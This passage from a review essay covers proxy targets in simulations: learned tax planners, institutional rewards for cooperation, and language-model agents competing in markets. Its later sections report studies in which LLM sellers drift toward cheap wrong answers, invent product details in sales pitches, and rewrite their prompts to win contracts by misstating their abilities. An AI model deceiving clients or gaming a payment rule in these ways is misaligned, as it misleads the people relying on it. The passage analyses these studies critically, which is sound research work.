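Here $w(z)$ is the value the government puts on extra money for people who earn more than $z$, and $\alpha(z)$ describes how incomes are distributed around $z$. The elasticity $e(z)$ is the percentage by which people's income rises if they keep 1% more of each additional coin they earn.

The planner scored 16% higher on its target than the Saez formula, which came second. Compared with the free market, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

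This comparison favoured the planner, because the Saez formula is designed to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, not equality times productivity. The formula also depended on an estimate of elasticity. In a second version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) dealt with both problems by training the planner on each target in turn and giving the Saez formula whichever elasticity worked best. With four agents, the planner still scored 12% higher than the formula on equality times productivity and 8% higher on weighted utility. With ten agents, it scored 8.6% and 2% higher, respectively. In a much simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner learned practically the same tax rates as the formula.

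One of those assumptions is that a change in one person's work doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on large incomes made the most skilled agent buy less wood and stone, so the poorest agents earned less even though the tax did not apply to them. The usual method of estimating elasticity misses this effect. It gave 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. If $w$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives a rate of 12%.

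### Moving income between tax years

The agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax. They did this under the Saez formula and the learned schedules, which had lower rates on some high incomes than on middle ones, but not under the US rates, which rise with income.

Suppose the tax rate is 40% on the first 100 coins an agent earns in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in tax. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 50. With the two rates swapped, earning everything in one year would raise its tax from 20 coins to 50.

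Alternating is easy for these agents because their utility depends on accumulated coins, so a year without income does them no harm. People who have to pay rent every month would find it harder.

Yearly income is a proxy for what an agent can afford to pay, and the agents exploited a gap in that measure. The planner still reached the highest score because it had trained with agents that already used the trick. But agents can only use tricks that the simulation allows, and these agents cannot hide income or move abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's lead over the Saez formula depends on what the simulation allows agents to do and on the choice of welfare measure.

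### What equality times productivity leaves out

The target measures coins but not labour. If every agent ends up with 10% more coins, the target rises by 10%, even if the agents had to work twice as hard to earn them.

It also values the agents' coins very unequally. If $x_{(1)}$ is what the poorest agent has and $x_{(n)}$ what the richest has, the product of equality and productivity works out as

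$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{2(n-k)}{n-1}\,x_{(k)}.$$

With four agents, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. A coin therefore counts double if it goes to the poorest agent and counts for nothing if the richest agent keeps it. These weights are hard to infer from the name "equality times productivity", though many people would accept them.

The weighted utility in the 2021 version does include labour. It adds up the agents' utilities, giving more weight to agents with fewer coins. Which tax system looked better depended on the target. The Saez formula always beat the US rates on weighted utility, but the US rates often beat it on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

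The 2020 version also included games in which people earned real money, in two batches of just under 60 participants each. Zheng and colleagues left out trading because they found no easy-to-use interface for it, and they lowered the income brackets because people earned less than the simulated agents. A tax schedule that the planner had learned did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and better on weighted utility, a target the planner had not trained on.

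### Language-model taxpayers and competing governments

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) kept equality times productivity as the target but used language models for both the planner and the taxpayers. Fifty simulated households decided how much to work and spend over 120 months. In the last third of the run, the planner scored higher than the Saez formula, the US rates and the free market, but inflation settled at about 8%, higher than under the Saez formula. Wang and colleagues consider this inflation healthy because it was stable. However, the target does not include prices, so any inflation rate that left wealth unchanged would have given the planner the same score.

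The free market had the lowest productivity in this simulation and the highest in Zheng and colleagues' version. Whether redistribution has to reduce output therefore depends on the simulation, and a planner trained in one could perform badly in the other.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, changed the target as well. They simulated up to 100 workers with skills drawn from US census data, and gave each a short biography, such as that of an entrepreneur who dislikes high taxes. The planner's target is

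$$G = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i},$$

where $u_i$ is a worker's utility, which includes the burden of labour, and $z_i$ is income before tax. In one version, a worker also loses utility if the language model judges that a person with that biography would be dissatisfied with the taxes. The target then partly measures a language model's opinion of how people would feel.

In that version, the learned schedule scored 93% higher than the US rates. A search starting from the learned schedule and trying variations of it scored 114% higher than the US rates. Workers needed time to adjust to a new schedule before the planner evaluated it. The planner reached 90% of the best possible score when a tax year lasted 128 steps, but only 62% when a tax year lasted eight.

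Dividing by income is meant to favour the poor, but it also means the target can rise when people earn less. Suppose a worker has a utility of 100 and an income of 50, and so adds 2 to the target. A higher tax then leads the worker to work less and earn only 25. Utility falls only to 80, because the worker gains free time and a share of the tax revenue. The worker is worse off but now adds 3.2 to the target. The planner does not seem to have raised the target this way, since Karten and colleagues report that incomes before tax stayed stable.

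In other runs, the workers elected a planner every year. In a group of three, two workers kept voting each other into office and had about a third more utility than the remaining worker. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and $G$ jumped when a good schedule won and drifted when a poor one did. Workers judged the candidates by how they themselves would fare, and a majority can gain from a schedule that lowers the total.

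In *The AI Economist* and its language-model successors, only one planner is in charge at a time. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several economies, each with its own government, and capital flows towards those with lower capital taxes. Each government maximises the logarithm of its own output times one minus the Gini index. This was the intended outcome for a single economy, but it is a local measure when there are several. If two governments have equal amounts of capital and only one cuts its tax rate, it gains exactly as much capital as the other loses. If both make the same cut, no capital moves.

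Guo and colleagues report that their learning method raised average output by 4.1% and lowered inequality of income and wealth by about 5% compared with a standard method. We can conclude from this that the governments learned better, but not how much competition between them worsened their results. To measure that, we would have to compare them with governments that share a single target.

The logarithm also makes the target depend on the unit of output. If output is 1,000,000 dollars, a 10% increase raises the target by 0.7%. If the program records the same output as 1,000 thousand dollars, the increase raises the target by 1.4%, and the government should accept more inequality in return for growth, even though the choice of unit should not affect tax policy.

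### Paying people to cooperate

An institution can also pay people directly for the behaviour it wants. Researchers usually judge such schemes by how many people cooperate and how little the institution spends. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) calls these two measures "proxy targets" and compares them with social welfare, defined as the population's total payoff minus the institution's cost. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to punishment and a second game.

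In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give another player a larger benefit $b$, and a defector gives nothing. In the public goods game, each cooperator in a group of $m$ players contributes $c$ to a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor $r$, where $1 < r < m$, and divided equally among all members, including defectors. In both games everyone is better off if all cooperate, but each player does better by defecting. Players tend to copy others with higher payoffs, and the selection intensity $\beta$ determines how strongly payoffs influence this copying.

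The institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, who receives $a\theta$. If the efficiency $a$ is below 1, part of the money is lost on the way, for example in administration. With $i$ cooperators, social welfare in the donation game is

$$W = i\,\big[\,b - c - (1-a)\,\theta\,\big].$$

For the public goods game, $(r-1)c$ replaces $b-c$. When $a = 1$, the formula does not depend on the reward, because the players gain exactly what the institution spends.

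The three targets can favour three different rewards. Take 100 players with $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, and suppose that a reward of 1.5 persuades 90 of them to cooperate, while persuading the last ten takes a reward of 3:

| Reward per cooperator | Cooperators | Institution's cost | Money lost | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 135 | 27 | 153 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 60 | 140 |

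An institution that minimises its spending offers no reward, and one that maximises cooperation offers a reward of 3, but welfare is highest at a reward of 1.5. Raising the reward from 1.5 to 3 brings in the last ten cooperators, who add 20 to the value created in the game. However, the institution then has to pay the higher reward to all 100 cooperators, which increases the money lost in transfer by 33. If no money were lost, welfare would be 200 at the higher reward and 180 at the lower one.

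In Nguyen and colleagues' model, cooperation always becomes more common as the reward increases, so maximising cooperation alone sets no upper limit on spending. Minimising cost alone means paying nothing. Institutions in earlier studies therefore looked for the cheapest reward that reached a required level of cooperation, such as 90%. How well this approach agrees with maximising welfare depends mainly on $a$ and $\beta$.

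When selection is weak, players hardly respond to payoffs, so an inefficient reward ($a < 1$) mostly wastes money, and paying nothing is best for both welfare and the budget. Under strong selection, the best reward for welfare is either zero or close to the amount that exactly cancels the disadvantage of cooperating. In a large population, that amount is about $c/a$, and it produces positive welfare only if $a$ is greater than about $c/b$. In the example above, rewards would therefore be worthwhile as long as at least a third of the money reached the players. In the 2025 simulations, the best reward for welfare differed only slightly from the cheapest effective one. But requiring too much cooperation can force the institution to pay more than is good for welfare.

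Nguyen and colleagues found that one reward served all three targets when $a = 1$, selection was strong enough, and the institution considered only rewards above a certain minimum. Under very weak selection, the reward made no difference to welfare.

When rewards are efficient ($a > 1$), welfare and cooperation both favour ever larger rewards and conflict with the budget.

These results are for populations in which anyone can meet anyone. The 2025 study also includes an agent-based model in which 10,000 agents on a grid play a similar game with their four neighbours and copy the most successful one. In one set of runs, the institution rewarded a cooperator only when few of its neighbours cooperated. Among the rewards that led more than 90% of agents to cooperate, the cheapest overall was about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest at 3.0. Nguyen and colleagues show welfare only on a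 scale from 0 to 1, so it is unclear how much welfare the population would lose under the cheaper reward.

### Is social welfare a better target?

Social welfare is also a chosen measure. Nguyen and colleagues prefer it because cooperation is valuable to society only if it brings a net benefit after the cost of promoting it. This is a good reason to prefer welfare to the other two targets, the number of cooperators and the institution's spending, because welfare includes both the cost of promoting cooperation and what that spending achieves.

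Their definition of welfare still ignores how payoffs are distributed, and it assumes that the money comes from outside the population, so no player pays the taxes that fund the rewards. When $a > 1$, maximising welfare also means spending without limit. If each coin spent gives a player 1.5 coins' worth of benefit, for example, more spending raises welfare even after everyone cooperates. No real programme could keep that up. The result depends on the assumption that $a$ stays the same however large the reward is.

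A less obvious problem is the period over which they add up welfare. For well-mixed populations, they start with one player who behaves differently from all the others, count every step until all players behave alike, and ignore everything after that. The total is therefore larger when the population takes longer to settle, which happens when neither behaviour has an advantage. With 100 players, $a = 1$ and very strong selection, their welfare formula gives 68% more welfare at the reward that exactly cancels the disadvantage of cooperating than at a slightly larger one. Yet by their formula for the long-run frequency of cooperation, the smaller reward leads to cooperation only half the time and the larger one almost always, so the larger reward would produce about twice as much welfare over the long run.

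The same choice affects their comparison of reward and punishment. A punishment costs the institution $\theta$ for each defector and lowers the defector's payoff, so both amounts reduce welfare. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that rewards are usually better. By their formula, if the two are equally efficient, rewards are better in a population of 100 whenever the efficiency is above about 9%. To show punishment raising welfare at all, they used a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating. But once everyone cooperates, the institution has nobody to punish and spends nothing, while an inefficient reward loses money on every cooperator at every step. If the calculation included those later steps, punishment would probably give higher welfare than reward whenever $a$ is below 1 and nearly everyone ends up cooperating.

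## Language-model agents competing for sales and rankings

In the tax and reward models, planners and institutions set a rule to reach a target for the whole group, but in a market often nobody has such a target. Customers pay for what they can see, and sellers that earn more stay in business and attract imitators. Several recent studies use language models as sellers to test how this pressure affects the quality and honesty of the models' work.

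As in the language-model simulations of shared stocks, an ordinary program sends each model a description of the situation and reads its reply. Fixed rules then determine which agents earn money or win customers.

The studies differ in what adapts. An agent can rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every task. The program can also change prompts across a population by replacing failing agents with altered copies of successful ones. Further training can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The models can also stay fixed while the texts they write change from round to round.

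### Cheaper answers and fewer correct ones

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which twenty agents sell answers to arithmetic problems. A typical problem is to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking switched off, so any working has to appear in the reply. They differ only in their system prompts.

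Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, it pays a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there is no fine, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. An agent goes bankrupt when its balance falls below zero. The program then picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random, has Claude write a variation of its prompt, and gives the new prompt to a replacement agent. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

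Repeatedly rewriting a prompt could change the agents even without a market, for example by making their instructions longer. A third version therefore has no payments, and the program replaces two agents at random each round.

| Market | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer | Average profit per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | -215 → 70 |
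| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | -209 → -60 |
| No payments | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | none |

The profits in the last column follow from the payment rules and the other averages. In the market that charged for tokens, the agents were losing much less money by the end, but nine out of ten answers were wrong. The population also used more tokens per correct answer, rising from about 835 in the first round to about 1,600 in the last. Most agents were still losing money, since an answer has to be under 100 tokens to make a profit, and the starting balances of replacement agents kept the market going.

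Without payments, accuracy and token use both rose, though neither change was statistically significant. Rewriting alone therefore does not explain the fall in accuracy and may have partly offset it. In the market with fines, rewriting may have caused part of the improvement.

Pilgrim and colleagues argue that accuracy fell because of selection on the population, not because any agent was exploiting a loophole. The agents could not have exploited one deliberately, because they had no memory, no feedback and no information about how the market paid them. The model that rewrote their prompts had no information about the market either. Some rewritten prompts happened to include instructions to work carefully, and others to give only the answer. Agents told to give only the answer spent less, survived longer and left more copies. By the last rounds, prompts included commands such as "Silence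 is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single original agent.

Accuracy fell along with token use because the model is much better at multiplying large numbers when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. An equation that the geneticist George Price developed for biological evolution shows how selection on one trait moves another. If $a_i$ is the accuracy of agent $i$ and $w_i$ is the number of agents that carry its prompt in the next round, including itself if it survives, selection changes average accuracy by

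$$\Delta \bar a = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_i, a_i)}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose $w_i$ falls linearly with token use $t_i$, so that $w_i = c - b\,t_i$. The change is then $-b\operatorname{Cov}(t_i, a_i)/\bar w$, which is negative whenever more accurate agents tend to use more tokens, even though the payment rule has no term for accuracy.

The argument about intent is convincing, and Smaldino and McElreath made the same one about careless labs. But the market still had a loophole, because it paid 100 units for a wrong answer. Through selection, agents came to exploit it without looking for it. Questioning them about their motives would have revealed nothing wrong, but checking their answers could have fixed the problem, as the fines did in the other market.

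Pilgrim and colleagues also chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy rises with token use in such problems. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and correct, so charging it for tokens might do no harm. Customers would also soon notice that most of the arithmetic answers were wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues see more danger in work that customers cannot or do not bother to check.

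### Rewriting documents for a fixed ranking

Many people now ask an AI system for advice instead of searching the web, so companies want these systems to cite their pages. Marketers call adapting pages for this purpose generative engine optimisation. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population of documents whose owners repeatedly adapt them in this way while the ranking system stays the same.

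The documents cover six areas, with 20 questions in each area and 5 to 10 competing documents per question. In each of a simulation's 20 rounds, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for every question, and the program labels the top 10% as winners. The program then measures 25 features of each document, such as its length, number of headings and density of citations, and finds the five that best distinguish winners from losers. GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the losers to make them more like the winners on those five features, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

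The average rank of the documents cannot improve, because one document moves up only when another moves down. Gao and colleagues report no gain in ranking scores. They measured how closely each document matched the winners' features and how well this match predicted the document's quality. The table gives averages over five runs, before the first rewrite and after 20 rounds. Similarity is how alike the documents for the same question are, with a maximum of 1.

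| Area | Correlation between match and quality | Average quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

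The correlation fell in all six areas, so the features that help a document win became a worse guide to its quality. This fits the definition of proxy failure, even though the goal, quality, hardly suffered, falling by at most 0.18 points and rising in retail. The documents also stayed about as diverse as before, despite the "homogenization" in CHASE's name. The main loss may be the effort of rewriting, since the owners as a group could gain nothing from it.

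To check whether rewriting alone had the same effect, Gao and colleagues ran a control in which the rewriting model targeted randomly chosen features. The correlation fell by 0.036 in news, compared with 0.104 in the main runs, and did not fall in retail or debate. They conclude that the decline comes from adapting to the ranking.

That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. In debate, the correlation in the control runs was only 0.009 at the start, so there was almost no correlation to lose. The correlations in the main runs also started low and did not fall steadily. In news, for example, the correlation was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start. Part of the decline may also be mechanical. Rewriting moves the losing documents towards the winners' features, and when most documents match those features about equally well, the remaining differences predict less.

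### Training on the audience's choice

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changes the models, whereas *CHASE* changes only the texts. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or story, a model writes two messages. GPT-4o-mini plays twenty people with different biographies, who each comment on both messages and choose one. In the simpler training method, the model learns to write more like the message that most of them chose. In the second, it also learns to predict their comments. El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the untrained ones on new material, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content.

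In sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs a gain from one model or training method with harm from another. The following figures match them properly, for the second method:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Share of messages with harmful content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
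| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%, populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%, populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%, encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%, encouraging unsafe behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell that the model had made this detail up. Their approval is a proxy for a good purchase, but it does not measure whether the pitch is true.

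El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation from Qwen on social media. In absolute terms, that is about three more posts in every hundred, and Llama's increase in misrepresentation is about three pitches in a thousand. To check GPT-4o's flags, people reviewed only 20 examples for each type of harm, which is too few to measure error rates when the harm is this rare.

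The harm also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar data instead of biographies, the trained models won at least as many extra contests on average. Misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populism by 19% in relative terms, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

A seller gains from this kind of training only while its competitors do not copy it. If two sellers train the same model in the same way, each again wins half the contests, but the additional misrepresentation remains. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom. The incentive for such a race is present in their experiments, but no seller retrains its model in response to a competitor.

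### Bidders that misstate their abilities

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own prompts to win contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders compete for a client who sees only what they say about themselves. In one example, the client has $5,000 and needs an online shop within 14 days. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, while the other can meet the deadline but charges $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both conditions. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that compares the bidders' statements with the facts.

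After a session, a bidder learns whether it won, reflects on the result and rewrites its instructions once. In the main test, the prompt neither allowed nor prohibited deception. Averaged over six models, the share of contracts won rose from 6% to 37% after the rewrite, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 48% to 63%. For GPT-5, the share of contracts won rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%.

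Even before any rewriting, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. The rewrite therefore strengthened an existing tendency.

The starting figures also have problems. They come from sessions where each bidder makes a single proposal, so the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen they are 88% and 52%. The two bidders together won at most 12% of these contracts, although the client was instructed to name a winner. Ying and colleagues do not explain this. Some of the increase in contracts won may therefore have causes other than better lies.

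In a smaller test with three models, Ying and colleagues guided the rewriting. When told to win by being the best option and not to lie, Gemini and Kimi made false claims in fewer turns (about 40%) than without guidance, but their false claims per session rose from fewer than four to more than five. Deceptive strategies also worked better on new contracts. After guidance to deceive in one scenario, Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine others, while Qwen won 67% after guidance to be honest. A deceptive bidder can promise any client to meet the deadline, but an honest pitch has to fit what the bidder can do.

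Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", a term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once most of the population uses it. A single rewrite by one bidder cannot establish that. The clients in their study also never discover that a bidder missed its deadline and never hire anyone twice, so bidders have no reputation to lose by lying.

### How far such results carry

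Unlike a conventional agent, which follows a formula, a language-model agent responds to how its instructions are phrased. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same incentive to defect as the donation game. They described the same strategic personality to the agents in a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing the layout moved the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by 1 point with another model.

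Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested how the wording and placement of a behavioural rule affect what agents do. They added the rule, a single sentence, to every agent's profile and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without it. In one of their simulations, four agents play a public goods game with 20 credits each per period, and they tried 26 wordings of each rule. For a rule stating that the agent dislikes ending up with less than the others, half of the wordings made agents contribute more often and half made them contribute less often. Another rule, to contribute about as much as one expects from the others, raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12 percentage points when it was at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 points near the beginning.

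The rule to take whichever option left the most credits was much more reliable. It lowered the share by 78.6 points, and all 26 wordings lowered it. The bidders in Ying and colleagues' arena had a similarly simple goal, to win the contract, so their behaviour may also be fairly robust to wording. But Ying and colleagues kept their prompts fixed, so they did not test this.

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment included such a test, though not by design. The rewriting produced 1,751 different prompts, and the correlation between token use and accuracy was about 0.8 in all three versions of the market. Their main finding therefore does not depend on one phrase, but they used only one model and one rewriting instruction.

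Liu and colleagues also found outcomes that appeared without the process meant to explain them. In a simulation of how cooperation spreads, 16 agents moved between tables and could see what others at their previous table had contributed. A sentence about doing what the people around you do raised contributions by 1.76 credits, from an average of 5.93. Contributions were already higher in the first period, before any agent had seen what another contributed, so imitation could not have caused that early increase. The sentence itself apparently made the agents more generous, although the result looks like cooperation spreading from person to person.

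In another case, agents told to say what they really think talked two and a half times as much in group discussions. The extra talk was supposed to make the groups' opinions more extreme, but they did not become significantly more so.

El and Zou's explanation has a similar gap. If their models learned to mislead because misleading messages win, deception should rise along with sales or approval. Yet Qwen misrepresented products more often after training while gaining almost nothing in sales, and Llama won more approval on social media with less disinformation. Training a model on its own messages may change how it writes even if the audience's choices play no part. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, and this comparison cannot separate the effect of the training itself from the effect of the audience's choices. A better comparison would be a model trained on randomly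 chosen messages, similar to the random replacement of agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

According to *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), an earlier review of 35 simulations with language models found that 22 were validated mainly by whether the agents seemed believable. Believable agents can still be a poor sample of people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that language-model agents tend towards an "average persona" and vary too little. Twenty customers played by one model may therefore have more similar tastes than twenty real customers, even if each has its own biography.

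El and Zou tested their sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This confirms the gain in approval, but the participants judged only descriptions and did not buy or use the products. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the harm.

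Whether models behave like people matters less when the agents do not represent people. Pilgrim and colleagues studied a commercial model doing a task it could do for a real customer, and only the market was artificial. El and Zou make a similar point about online shops where a buyer's AI assistant reads the sales pitches, because a simulated audience would then be close to the real one. Such an assistant could also check whether the watch case is really made of silicone.

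## When optimising a local measure harms the whole

Each of the seven kinds of model contains a measure that agents or selection increase and an outcome that somebody wants. The models go wrong for different reasons. The table lists one main example of each kind.

| Case | What each agent sees | Group rule | Intended outcome | Gap | What makes it worse | Remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
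| Crowded bar | its share of a night's value | equal division | total value of all nights | side-effect | more agents than good places | difference reward: weekly total of 13.05 instead of 3.25 |
| Fishing fleet | its own profit | fleet-wide quota | red fish caught plus blue fish left | side-effect, often perception | catch rates that stay high as the stock falls | closing waters near the port for part of the year: score of 1.48 instead of 1.00 |
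| Banks | recent volatility | value-at-risk limit | small trading losses at a given leverage | perception and side-effect | banks large enough to move prices | slower adjustment; constant leverage for large banks |
| Research labs | nothing relevant | the most published lab founds the next one | reliable findings | measurement | only the top scorer reproduces | a fifth of small grants for the most rigorous labs |
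| Competition on a score | all scores and the survival threshold | low scorers risk replacement | contribution to the goal | measurement | easy shortcuts to a high score | letting agents choose their practice: they settle closer to the goal |
| Taxes | its own coins and labour | yearly income tax, shared out equally | equality times productivity | measurement | lower rates on some high incomes | training the planner with agents that shift income |
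| Language-model sellers | nothing about the market | a fee per answer, a charge per token | correct answers | measurement | accuracy depends on length | fines for errors: 94% correct instead of 10% |

Optimising a local measure can harm the whole by making the outcome worse than it was at the start, or by keeping it below the best possible result. In the bar, equal division left the group slightly worse off than the random choices it started with, and in the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell far below its starting level. In the tax model, the agents found a way to pay less, which kept the outcome below what it might have been but did not make it worse than before. The planner still scored higher than any other rule. The first kind of harm requires stronger conditions than the second, and general claims about proxies often do not distinguish them.

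### Features that the measure leaves out

A measure often leaves out things that matter because they are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimising such a measure makes things worse. In its model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and a person's true utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Attribute $i$ cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. All attributes draw on the same limited resources, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The person relies on a robot to change the world, but can only give it a proxy that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes. The robot then raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

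If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

That may or may not be bad for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility eventually falls below any level $u$, whichever attributes the proxy contains, if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every $u$, the states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have a utility of at least $u$ form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or brings utility below $u$. The second is that the floor of an attribute missing from the proxy is low enough.

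The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, both floors are zero, and the resource constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each and a utility of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each, and the robot uses up the spare resources before it takes any from beauty:

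| Stage | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| No spare resources left | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Back to the starting utility | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness reduces beauty by two units. If beauty could fall as low as -10 instead of stopping at zero, happiness would end only slightly higher, at 4.32, and true utility would fall to -5.68.

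Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each and a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes and the other two fall to zero, the two in the proxy end at 7.1 each and utility is 14.1. True utility eventually declined for every pair of attributes they tried.

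Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may be high enough to prevent a loss. If his example starts with 2 of each attribute instead of 3, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the person gains even from a very lopsided proxy. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we compress utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, the robot ends in the same corner, with the same unwanted result, but compactness no longer holds.

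He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. Optimising the proxy then misses the best state. Actual Balance holds if some missing attribute is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they were. The example satisfies Actual Balance when it starts with 3 of each attribute, but only Minimal Balance when it starts with 2 of each. Both conditions also require less information about utility than compactness does, because Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best and Actual Balance only on how states rank.

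Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the decline follows in a single step once we know that the missing attributes end at their floors. It is still useful because it makes us ask, in a real case, whether any amount of what we measure could make up for losing all of something we don't. In the market for arithmetic it clearly couldn't, since a wrong answer is useless however cheap it is. In the model of careless labs, Actual Balance fails if the goal counts only true findings, but it can hold if false findings count against a lab.

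The results also describe only the end of the process, not how long the early gains last. A regulator who stops in time may never see the decline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold the attributes missing from the proxy fixed. With beauty fixed at 3, the robot can raise utility to 6.58, almost the best possible, and further gains in the proxy can do no harm. The second is to change the proxy as circumstances change. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. A proxy made of the most sensitive attributes improves true utility for a while if the robot does not waste resources. The person then chooses a new proxy. Combining the remedies, so that each proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes while the others stay fixed, eventually leads to the best state.

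Neth objects that somebody who could measure every attribute and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead stopping when things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is going up or down, but even that may be hard to tell, because the effects may come late or the change may have another cause. The fishing fleet that agreed to stop at half the original stock had a rule of this kind, but a misleading catch rate led it to keep fishing until only a tenth was left.

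### Errors with heavy tails

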